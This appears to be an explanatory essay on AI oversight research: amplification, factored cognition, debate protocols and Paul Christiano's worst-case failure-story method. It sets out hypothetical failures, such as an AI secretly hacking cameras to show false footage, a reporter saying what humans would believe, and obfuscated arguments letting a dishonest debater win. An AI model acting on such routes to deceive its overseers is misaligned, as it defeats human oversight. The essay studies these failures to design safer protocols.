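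In an earlier benchmark on this puzzle, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that. Meyerson and colleagues also cite work on long-horizon execution, or carrying out tasks with many dependent steps, in which models failed at long tasks even when given a correct plan. According to the same work, small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of tasks a model can complete. By the formula above, a model that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693.

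For the 20-disk puzzle, they gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

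$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Under this formula, a small lead is enough because the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

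The result is strong evidence that voting can control random errors in a task where every step counts. The experiment also gave some evidence about shared errors. In a preliminary test on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two runs of the model never failed on the same step. But over the full puzzle, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than the once or twice, at most, that would be expected if errors were independent.

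Many of these double failures involved very long or badly formatted answers, which suggested that the model had become confused. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) was wrong. The system threw out such answers and sampled again, which removed some of the double failures. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. So the copies shared some errors, but no error was common enough to win the vote on any step.

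According to Meyerson and colleagues, the method works if a correct answer to each step is likely to come up and no wrong answer is more likely. The puzzle meets this condition because the model had the right strategy and each step was tiny. The researchers set out to measure how well models carry out clear instructions, and left finding a good decomposition to other research. Because the puzzle's correct decomposition was known in advance, the experiment could not show what happens when a decomposition depends on unanswerable subquestions. It also did not test whether errors grow over successive rounds of amplification, because the researchers did not train a new model on the results.

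*LEAD* (2026) uses two similar puzzles, the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of coloured pieces swap places along a line in $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, where $n$ is the number of pieces of each colour. The paper's answer format separates mistakes in choosing a move from mistakes in recording the new position. One of the methods it compares gives the model only the current position at each step, so mistakes in its earlier reasoning cannot mislead it. Amplification gets some of the same benefit by giving subquestions to separate copies. But if one step records the wrong position, the next starts from it, and a copy that hasn't seen the earlier moves will find it hard to notice the mistake. These experiments also concern errors in execution, since the prompts include strategies for solving both puzzles.

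### Judges who see one step of an argument

Experiments with people have examined the problem of bad decompositions more directly. The research organisation Ought (2020) studied factored cognition, the attempt to do complex intellectual work by dividing it among people who each see only a small part. In one experiment, participants judged claims about film reviews they had not read.

An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted the main claim only if the judges accepted every step.

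Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, using 2,722 judgments. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Adding subclaims and quotations gave each argument about four steps on average, and the method then accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Versions that went straight from quotations to the main claim reached 65%, and the experiment could not establish whether the subclaims helped.

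The 69% figure is also optimistic, because Ought chose the passing threshold and the method of combining judges' estimates after seeing the results. Three other settings gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and combining several judges' estimates should reduce this kind of random error. The low number of true claims accepted is also consistent with errors compounding across steps. If a true claim must pass four steps, with an independent 80% chance of passing each, it is accepted only 41% of the time.

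To examine individual cases, Ought passed a step only if the judges' 25th-percentile estimate of the probability that it was valid was above 50%. Under this rule, the method wrongly accepted nine of the 25 false claims. About three-quarters of the judges must therefore have thought each step in those nine arguments was more likely valid than not, so a majority vote would also have accepted them.

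In eight of the nine cases, judges had missed that key evidence was absent. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political message reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message. The second expert could see the gap but was allowed to answer only with quotations, and no quotation stated it.

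Other steps were impossible to judge correctly from the material provided. One argument that a film was about high-school activists relied on the review's references to "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. True claims could be hard to support with a short quotation too, because a review might make clear over two paragraphs that a film is avant-garde without ever saying so.

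This resembles Barnes's problem on a small scale, since the decomposition contained a question that judges could not answer from the information they had. But the experts knew the answers, and anyone in doubt could have read the whole review in a few minutes. A tree too large for anyone to work through in full is a harder case. Ought hoped to show that accuracy improves with deeper trees, and eventually to judge claims about whole collections of books, but these trees had at most two layers.

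### Wentworth's objection from ordinary work

In the film experiment, experts who had read the whole text did the splitting. Ought's *Factored Cognition* also lists a relay experiment, in which participants had to decide for themselves how to divide up a programming puzzle. Each person worked for about ten minutes and left notes for the next, who had not seen the problem before.

The groups struggled. Some participants opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and used up their time reading it. Others made progress when the notes contained a task they could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

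John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought this failure was predictable because, in his view, anyone who has worked at a company knows that people are bad at dividing intellectual work into independent pieces. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert. Companies have long had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but they still have no general solution. Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, as on a production line. But an oversight scheme based on decomposition works only if nearly every important problem divides well, and a single part that does not can ruin the whole result.

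He also described how a large tree of honest workers might produce shared errors. Someone near the bottom comes up with a persuasive but false message, and others find it important enough to pass upwards. More persuasive messages travel further, so in an enormous tree, the messages that reach the top may be the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true.

One reply was that companies have conflicts of interest, whereas copies of one model could all have the same goal. Wentworth answered that most people in bureaucracies are already trying to help, and that small firms whose staff largely agree on their goals still have trouble coordinating. Another reply was that amplification can approximate organisations larger than any company could be. If each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds approximate an organisation of $2^{100}$ workers, which might be able to use quite different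 strategies. Wentworth saw no reason why this would help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Defenders of factored cognition also questioned how much the relay showed. One had predicted that ten minutes would be too short for people to explain a hard problem to each other, and would have been more hopeful with thirty. Ought had deliberately chosen difficult tasks on which success would have supported a case for safety, so failure did not rule out the approach. The failure might also have been due to the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software.

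These doubts about the relay are reasonable, but the wider evidence from ordinary work still makes it unlikely that people with little time and no shared method can split arbitrary problems well. That evidence applies less strongly to a trained model, which can practise a method of splitting problems over many rounds and then use it in every copy.

Wentworth found this last point the most convincing of the replies. Each person in a company has to learn how to work with the others, so a complicated method takes more training as the company grows, while developers would have to teach it to a model only once. But he thought that if amplification depends on such a method, testing it on groups of people should be a high priority.

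## The view that a plausible failure story is enough

Wentworth wanted developers to test amplification on groups of people before relying on it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent both debate and amplification, has defended the stricter view that researchers can reject a scheme before anyone tests it. In *My research methodology* (2021), he rules out a way of training AI if he can tell any plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system or is uncompetitive. An egregiously misaligned system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. A method is uncompetitive if developers who use it would fall well behind those who don't.

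On this view, obfuscated arguments and accumulated errors count against a scheme as soon as someone can describe how they might plausibly lead to one of those two outcomes, even if nobody has measured how often such arguments or errors occur.

### Reasons for rejecting schemes on paper

Most methods for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on what neural networks learn and how they generalise, both of which may change as models grow. Christiano wanted a method that would work however those facts turned out. This is a stricter requirement, but he thought it could also make the research easier.

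Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, so researchers can evaluate many ideas quickly. They can also use simple or extreme examples, since an algorithm that works in every plausible case must work in those too. An algorithm that works in a wide range of such examples has a good chance of working even if nobody knows what future AI will look like or how fast it will advance.

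The last reason matters most for the safety claim, because experiments can cover only the systems that exist when researchers run them.

One commenter thought the promise of speed was misleading. Researchers can discard an algorithm after finding a single plausible failure story, but they have to rule out every such story before accepting an algorithm. That seems to require the detailed understanding of its behaviour that they had hoped to do without. Christiano replied that they could move fast until they found an algorithm for which failure stories were hard to think of, and that they were still a long way from that point.

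### The inaccessible-information story

Christiano first applied the method to a simple scheme based on human feedback. An AI predicts what a set of cameras would show if it followed various plans, people rate the predicted footage, and the AI looks for plans that they would rate highly. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and makes them show pleasant but false footage. Christiano thought this was likely to happen eventually but far from certain. Because the story was consistent with everything he knew, he looked for another scheme.

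Debate and amplification are natural next steps, because AI assistants could point out consequences that the raters had missed. Christiano's failure story for them goes as follows:

1. An AI learns how the world works by watching a great deal of video. Training searches through many possible models of physics and keeps one that predicts the footage well.
2. This model also predicts events that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are valuable, and nothing else can replace them.
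3. The search took far more work than the AI can do when it answers a question, and its intermediate results are too numerous and complex for the AI to have memorised. So there seems to be no way to break the search into pieces for copies of the AI or for a debater.
4. If people don't trust the model and refuse to use it, they fall behind competitors who do use it.
5. If they do trust it, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of view hack the cameras. Amplification gives people no access to what the model predicts about those computers, so they cannot tell that the plan is bad.

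The scheme is uncompetitive if people take step 4 and may be egregiously misaligned if they take step 5, so Christiano's rule excludes it either way.

Suppose training compared a million models of physics on a billion frames of video and kept the one that did slightly better than the rest. A person asks why they should believe its prediction about a computer in the next room. The reason is that this model won the comparison, but no assistant can repeat the comparison or remember the scores, so the person has nothing to split into subquestions.

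Rohin Shah, first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, saw this as a clearer and more general version of an older objection about translation, much like the example Barnes cited.

Obfuscated arguments make the failure in this story harder to avoid, although it could happen without a dishonest debater or a build-up of small mistakes. Even if a model could memorise all the intermediate results, people would still have to supervise it through an enormous tree of arguments. Christiano thought debate and amplification would probably fail on trees of that size because of the problems Barnes had described.

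### A counterexample that had to be repaired

Christiano's next candidate was imitative generalisation, which Barnes explained in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021) with photographs of dogs. If every husky in a labelled set of photos is standing on snow, a neural network may learn that a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky, and then fail on huskies standing on grass. A person would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, even though both rules fit the labelled photos equally well.

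Imitative generalisation makes use of this human judgement by searching for written instructions $z$ that score highly on

$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled photos, $P_H(z)$ is how plausible a person finds the instructions $z$, and $P_H(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability the person gives to label $y$ for photo $x$ when following those instructions. Trained models imitate the person's judgements so that the search can run quickly. People then use the best instructions to label new photos. Barnes called the idea more a research proposal than an algorithm, partly because it is unclear how to put everything a network learns into a form people can understand.

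Christiano hoped to do the same with video. If the search found a description of the world that people could understand and use to predict the footage, it might also let them work out whether someone had hacked the camera.

He then told a story in which this fails. The AI's model of the world describes only atoms, and the AI has found an easy way to read the video data directly off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. People could predict the video from a description containing just the simulation and this trick. Suppose someone adds a useful fact $s$, such as which atoms make up the camera. The plausibility term becomes

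$$\log P_H(z,s)=\log P_H(z)+\log P_H(s\mid z)\le\log P_H(z)$$

The added fact does not improve the predictions, so the total score can only stay the same or fall. With natural logarithms, it falls by about 0.1 if the person is 90% sure of the fact. The search therefore tends to leave out the facts people need to understand what is happening.

Christiano found that his story was inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of physics that includes itself. But he thought a more complicated version of the story had the same basic problem. An AI has to reason about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be more detailed than human ones, or simply alien to people. Again, nothing in the search would favor including a translation. Christiano concluded that this version could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the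 scheme.

So a theoretical counterexample can be wrong too. If Christiano had stopped at the first version, he would have rejected imitative generalisation because of something that cannot happen. The repaired version is more plausible but harder to check, because it does not specify what the alien concepts would be.

Another commenter questioned how even the first version would end in egregious misalignment, since people would presumably notice that they could not predict the things they cared about and could have the AI search again. A defender of the story might answer that endless searching would make the scheme uncompetitive, but would then have to show that the extra searches take too many resources.

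### Is the standard too high?

Christiano's case against a scheme can be put as a short argument:

1. An acceptable scheme must be safe and competitive in the worst plausible case.
2. There is a plausible story in which this scheme is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.
3. Therefore the scheme is not acceptable as a worst-case solution.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the scheme must reject a premise. Many people told Christiano that the first premise made the task impossible, since any algorithm would surely go wrong under some conditions. A commenter called Ofer offered a story that would defeat every competitive scheme that trains helper models, including debate and amplification. Suppose no model is both useful enough to help people build or check safe AI and simple enough for them to be sure it is safe without another helper. Any such scheme would then have to train a dangerous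 helper at some point. Ofer compared this to evolution, in which the first mammal may have been simple enough and humans may be useful enough, but perhaps no animal in between was both.

Shah similarly worried that a critic could object to any proposal on the grounds that people cannot fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns. He wrote a general template: the designers fail to consider some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and then the overlooked circumstance arises.

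Christiano replied that this was roughly where he started. He then adds detail, asking what rule the model learned, why training would favour it and how it leads to disaster. He drops the story if the details contradict each other, and looks for a new algorithm if he becomes convinced that the remaining details could be filled in consistently. The template alone is not enough to reject a scheme. But nobody can specify every parameter of an imaginary model, so he has to decide when to stop adding detail. Shah accepted this but did not think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions about it.

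Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and said this estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". If every algorithm seemed to fail, he might add an assumption about the world and discard the failure stories that violated it. If that did not work, he would look for a general account of why the problem is hard, which he would count as a second kind of success.

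These replies justify searching for a worst-case solution, but they do not show that developers should refuse to use anything less, especially if no such solution exists.

### When is a story plausible?

Shah asked how Christiano knew that a story was compelling enough to make him go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano answered that he treated a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a low bar.

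Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, also required only a plausible failure story to reject a training method. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers train it to answer questions about the vault, using only cases simple enough for people to know the right answers. The AI might learn to report what is happening in the vault, or to say what a person watching the footage would believe. Both behaviours would produce the same answers throughout training, but only the first would reveal that a thief had tampered with the camera.

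Christiano, Cotra and Xu rejected the strategy because nothing ruled out training producing the second, though they did not claim that it would. They count any test case that is logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely.

Critics say that such stories are unrealistic because real networks don't reason so neatly. Christiano agreed that they don't, but expected powerful models to take some steps that resemble logical deduction or modelling physics. He knew of no scheme that works because a model is complicated, and he doubted that a scheme that failed on simple reasoning would succeed on messy reasoning. This is a fair reason to take simple cases seriously, though a scheme could depend on some regularity in real networks that the simple cases leave out.

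Christiano conceded that "plausible" is vague. Computer scientists looking for a hard case for an algorithm may start with a rough idea, such as a network of two dense clusters joined by a few links. They can then specify every link, but nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world. Christiano thought this was usually a difference of degree in practice. He also pointed out that cryptographers began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only later settled on exact definitions.

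Applying this standard takes a lot of judgement, as Christiano's own change of mind about amplification illustrates. Shah asked him why the old translation objection had become a reason to replace amplification. Christiano said that amplification had probably always had failure stories. Until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions. He saw no clear line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it.

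An obfuscated argument is also not yet a complete failure story by this standard. A debater who wins with a false answer about the factors of a number has not deceived anyone about its own intentions, and no developer has fallen behind. A critic could complete the story in two ways. The judge could accept a large, flawed argument that a dangerous plan is safe, or could reject all large arguments and lose so many correct answers that other developers pull ahead. In the second case, Barnes's completeness problem becomes a competitiveness problem. Both endings might be plausible, but the RSA-2048 example alone doesn't establish either one.

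### Kokotajlo's five standards

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress, compared Christiano's method with other standards in a comment on *My research methodology*. He listed five, from the least to the most demanding:

- Naive: someone can tell a story about how the scheme works. He expected many AI companies to stop here.
- Typical-case: people have tried hard to think of failures, and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome. He expected this of the better companies, with large and respected safety teams.
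- Worst-case: people have tried hard and cannot think of a plausible failure. This is how he understood Christiano's method.
- Ordinary paranoia: they cannot think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
- Security mindset: they also have an explicit argument that the scheme won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The table shows what each standard implies when people have searched hard and found only one failure story.

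| Standard | Story is 10% likely | Story is far-fetched but possible | Story is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | accept | accept | accept |
| Typical-case | accept | accept | accept |
| Worst-case | reject | accept | accept |
| Ordinary paranoia | reject | reject | accept |
| Security mindset | reject | reject | reject unless there is an argument for safety |

A person who thinks the inaccessible-information story has a 10% chance of coming true should therefore accept amplification under the typical-case standard and reject it under the worst-case one. Two people who agree on every fact could reach opposite verdicts by applying different standards. The story about simulated atoms belongs in the last column. Once Christiano found the inconsistency in it, the story was no reason to reject imitative generalisation, even for a paranoid critic, although the scheme would still lack the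 safety argument that a security mindset requires.

Kokotajlo pointed out that a loose reading of "plausible" makes Christiano's method resemble ordinary paranoia, while a strict reading makes it resemble the typical-case standard. Christiano saw little difference between worst-case thinking and ordinary paranoia. He saw plausibility as a spectrum, and hoped the best remaining failure story would become less and less plausible until it was obviously no threat.

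The inventors of debate seem to have held it to different standards. Christiano says Irving was never as worried about these problems as he was, partly because Irving wanted a scheme good enough to work in practice.

### Putting the burden of proof on the scheme

A still stricter view requires no failure story. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to it in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He complained that Christiano's answers to individual objections seemed to make other problems worse, and that he could see no single, concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts worked together. If supporters cannot describe such a version, critics have nothing definite to refute, and on this view the supporters have not yet earned any trust.

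In the comments on Christiano's post, one person observed that most possible bridge designs would collapse, but anyone could make money betting that real bridges will stay up on the day they are finished. Another replied that this works only because somebody knows how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody can yet do the same for advanced AI.

The best argument for this view is that a search for failures depends on the skill of the people doing it. If they find nothing, the scheme may be safe, or they may have missed something. This matters most when a failure would be catastrophic and developers could not learn from it.

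A lack of proof is a reason to withhold the safety claim, but it does not show that a scheme fails, and it has little bearing on the practical claim. It is also unclear what would count as enough proof. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked whether Christiano would want something like the security proofs used in cryptography before letting a system become superintelligent. Christiano said he would want proofs where possible, along with tests on hostile inputs and experiments that deliberately made the training conditions worse. He didn't expect a complete proof of safety. He thought researchers would, at best, have convincing arguments and some years of looking for a plausible failure without finding one.

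### What remains for experiments

Christiano concluded from the camera story that human feedback cannot handle the worst plausible case, but he left open when or whether the failure would occur. A plausible failure story can therefore refute the claim that a scheme is safe in every plausible case, but it cannot by itself refute a safety claim that allows for some errors.

Christiano also expected most schemes to depend on quantities that researchers have to measure. For example, they might need to find out whether models can learn certain tasks easily enough, or whether a safe method costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as an unsafe one. Even if theorists found a very good algorithm, he expected the applied work to be orders of magnitude larger than theirs. He gave about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He wanted both kinds of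 research to go on at the same time.

The amount of computing power a scheme needs is especially important because *Eliciting latent knowledge* rejects debate and amplification for needing too much. Its example is a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Training a model that can also explain to people why a protein folds as it does might take far more computing power. If so, developers with a limited budget would have AI systems that exploit facts their assistants cannot explain.

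*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) objects that this is a weak reason to reject the two schemes. Its author had expected a fatal flaw in how the debaters would play, but found only that the schemes might need a lot of computing power. A well-designed scheme would require enough of it, and the owner of a diamond has little reason to choose a cheaper vault that doesn't protect it. The author accepted that cost could matter a great deal to companies racing each other. The strength of the counterexample therefore depends on how much the extra computing would cost and how much of that developers would be willing to pay, and theoretical arguments alone cannot settle either question.

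### Whether the method has changed

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that adopted his method, and neither he nor ARC seems to have withdrawn it. In 2024, *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research* said ARC was unsatisfied with any algorithm if its researchers could see a plausible story about how it would eventually break down. ARC's home page still had the same wording in June 2026. Both texts acknowledge that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

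ARC's research has since changed, however. Christiano, who has returned as executive director, says in *Returning to ARC* that his main focus will be explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour and using those explanations to detect and correct misalignment. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher who does not speak for the whole organisation, describes a plan to estimate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Researchers would base the estimate on the model's internal workings, so they would not have to wait for a catastrophic output to appear in tests. They would then train the model until the estimated probability was acceptably small.

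Parts of this plan rely on average cases. One central principle is that such estimates should be at least as accurate as those from sampling, averaged over random networks of a given design. The estimates also rest on unproven assumptions, and the researchers plan to correct them when they fail. But worst cases still shape the work. Someone could in principle disguise a finished network so thoroughly that no efficient analysis would reveal how it works, so the researchers want to watch its structure form during training.

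## The view that a counterexample refutes a guarantee and calls for a new protocol

When Christiano finds a convincing failure story, he looks for a different way to train AI. Irving, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras responded to obfuscated arguments by changing the rules of debate. They have not defended this as a general method, but they use it as one in their papers. They treat debate as a family of protocols, each with its own theorem about what honest play achieves. A counterexample refutes the guarantee people hoped to prove for one protocol, and theorists then design another whose guarantee survives it.

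In the recursive protocol, Bob has to pick out Alice's false subclaim. The RSA-2048 example shows that he may know a flaw exists without being able to find it. Doubly-efficient debate (2023) makes flaws easier to find, and prover-estimator debate (2025) lets Bob do well without finding them.

### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice must write out her entire argument in steps simple enough for a person to judge. Bob can check the steps and point to a false one, and the human judge rules only on that step. Alice can no longer hide a flaw behind a claim that nobody can check, because such a claim would not count as a step. The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the honest debaters' work as well as the judge's.

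In an argument with a million steps, the judge checks only one, but Alice still has to write them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to making a programmer document how and why every piece of their code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, doubly-efficient debate on a full tree of subclaims takes too long to be feasible in most cases.

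### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursive structure but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. These estimates imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split.
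4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with, and they repeat the process from step 2, starting from Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the scoring compares Bob's probability with the verdict.

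In this protocol Alice chooses where to continue, so she has to know where Bob's probabilities are wrong, whereas in earlier protocols Bob chose and had to know where Alice was wrong.

Later rounds count for more. The designers choose a number $\rho$, which sets how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its subclaims, and each round has $\rho$ times the weight of the one before. With $\rho = 4$ and two rounds of splitting, the weights are:

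| Stage | What Alice's reward depends on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The probability Bob gives to her answer | 1/64 |
| First split | The gap between Bob's opening probability and the one his new estimates imply | 1/16 |
| Second split | The same gap for the subclaim Alice picked | 1/4 |
| Human verdict | The gap between Bob's last probability and the verdict | 1 |

### Why honesty pays

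Suppose the true answer is yes and Alice says so. If Bob honestly puts the probability at 100%, Alice gets the opening reward of 1/64 and then has no errors to exploit.

Suppose Bob says 0%. Alice loses the opening reward and declares his probability too low. If Bob then gives honest estimates for her subclaims, those estimates imply that the main claim is true. The gap is 100 percentage points, and Alice gains 1/16.

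Bob could keep lying and choose estimates that still imply 0%. But if the argument meets the stability condition with $\rho = 4$, he can only be wrong by 100 points about the main claim if he is wrong by at least 25 points about one of the subclaims. Alice picks that subclaim. If Bob gives honest estimates at the second split, she gains at least 1/4 times the weight of 1/4, which is 1/16 again. If he lies there too, he must be wrong by at least 1/16 about some final claim, and he loses that amount at full weight when the human judges it.

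So Alice gets at least 1/16 whenever Bob stops lying, four times what she would have got from an honest Bob. Each delay can shrink his error by a factor of four, but the weights grow by the same factor. This works against any Bob, however much computing power he has, but Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim that might come up.

### How Bob stops a liar without finding the flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In the original recursive protocol, Bob would have to guess, and he would miss the false subclaim nine times out of ten.

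In prover-estimator debate, Bob can report what he knows. He gives the main claim a probability of 0%. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates agree with his opening probability, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them.

She picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1 (before weighting). One time in ten she has picked the false subclaim and loses 0.9. Her average gain is

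$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0$$

Splitting the subclaim into ten more does not help her, because Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true. If a human then judges one of them, Alice gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is again zero. She also gets no opening reward, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right, whereas an honest answer would have earned her something. She could profit from the lie only if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw is.

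The general proof uses the same idea. Bob's probabilities do not have to be accurate, as long as Alice cannot tell them from the truth on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a procedure in which Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. The procedure repeatedly looks for a test, built from things Alice can do, that distinguishes his estimates from the truth, and uses it to correct them. After a limited number of corrections, no such test remains. Once the corrections have been found, Bob only has to apply them, so he needs little more computing power than Alice.

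"Little more" assumes that each split has few subclaims. With $q$ subclaims at each split, the bound on Bob's size contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Nobody can run the procedure, because every correction uses the right answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

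### Stability in numbers

An argument is $\rho$-stable if small errors in its subclaims have only a limited effect on its conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Then, however those errors are related to each other, stability requires that

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, all of which are true. Someone who is 99% confident in each and treats the errors as independent will be only about 37% confident in the conclusion, the same figure as for the 100-step task in amplification. If they instead believe that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one, they will still be 99% confident in each subclaim but have zero confidence in the conclusion.

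A conclusion that needs only a majority of 101 independent pieces of evidence to be correct stays reliable when confidence in each piece falls from 99% to 60%. At 99%, a wrong majority is practically impossible, and at 60%, the majority is still right about 98% of the time.

The table gives the confidence left in a true conclusion when each judgement is 99% reliable.

| What the conclusion needs | Independent errors | Worst possible pattern of errors |
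|---|---|---|
| All of 100 subclaims, all true | 37% | 0% |
| A majority of 101, all true | practically 100% | 98% |
| A majority of 99, of which 66 are true | practically 100% | 96% |
| A majority of 99, of which 50 are true | 73% | 50% |

The smallest values of $\rho$ for these arguments are 100, about 2, about 4 and 50, respectively. So a majority vote can also be fragile if it is close. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect small values of $\rho$ where people settle a question by weighing many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in experimental science and the law. Their example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. Serious flaws in up to a sixth of all the studies would leave the majority verdict unchanged.

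The early preprint with the faulty theorem defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the others. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition, which now limits the error in each subclaim's own probability.

### What stability buys

Stability is a condition for completeness because it lets honest Alice win. Suppose she defends a true conclusion with 100 true subclaims, all of them necessary, under rules that set $\rho$ at 4 and allow one split. Bob falsely gives the conclusion a 0% chance of being true, says that exactly one subclaim is false, and gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent, so Alice can only pick a subclaim and get 0.01 when the judge finds it true. Against an honest Bob, she would have got 1/16, about six times as much.

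Here dishonest Bob gives the same estimates that an honest Bob would give against an obfuscated argument. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments. Alice can still win if she knows a different, stable argument for the same conclusion, and training would push her to use it.

The designers could instead set $\rho$ at 100 and accept the argument. But then the honest reward falls to 1 in 10,000, and the debate saves nothing over checking all 100 steps. Repeatedly splitting the claim in two does not avoid this. Each split has a $\rho$ of only 2, but reaching 100 steps takes seven rounds, and the factors multiply to $2^7$, or 128.

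Soundness does not require stability. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where $d$ is the number of rounds of splitting and $\eta$ is an error that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. Honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. If she answers wrongly a fifth of the time, she can earn at most 80% of that plus $\eta$, even if all her false arguments are obfuscated. Developers could therefore use her average reward to check whether training had worked, provided Bob was playing well.

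These guarantees are about averages, and a single debate may reward the wrong side. A further theorem gives conditions under which training would end with an Alice who is almost always right. With $\rho = 4$ and two rounds of splitting, the theorem guarantees more than 95% accuracy only if Alice has a stable argument on all but one question in 6,400, and knows the answers to all of the argument's subclaims just as often. The requirement is this strict because she could lose as much on one bad question as she earns on 64 good ones. Training might work well without these conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

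### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the technical work when the protocol appeared in 2025, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that split questions up. She thought the protocol did not solve the examples she and Christiano had given.

In the RSA-2048 example, Bob's honest proof and Alice's claims about her intervals each fail if one step is false, so prover-estimator debate does not distinguish between them.

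The paper's authors agreed with her. They had already said that their work did not establish whether most questions have stable arguments, and they hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that would bring out obfuscated arguments.

Another researcher asked Barnes to explain her verdict, arguing that a proof of soundness should be significant news to the many people who had thought obfuscation lets liars win. Barnes replied that she had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem. They disagreed mainly about what people had believed beforehand. Barnes is right on the narrower question of whether the protocol handles the original examples, and the paper accepts that the protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable.

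She also found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a little misleading and expected the authors to change it. They kept it in the July 2026 version, although in the abstract they claim only to "mitigate" the problem under certain stability assumptions.

Barnes suggested that a better repair would recognise when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch would contain a flaw if there were one, as they may with a mathematical proof but not with Alice's intervals. Such a protocol could accept the kind of long proofs that prover-estimator debate rejects. But it would still miss anything a model has learned but cannot support with an argument people understand.

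### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

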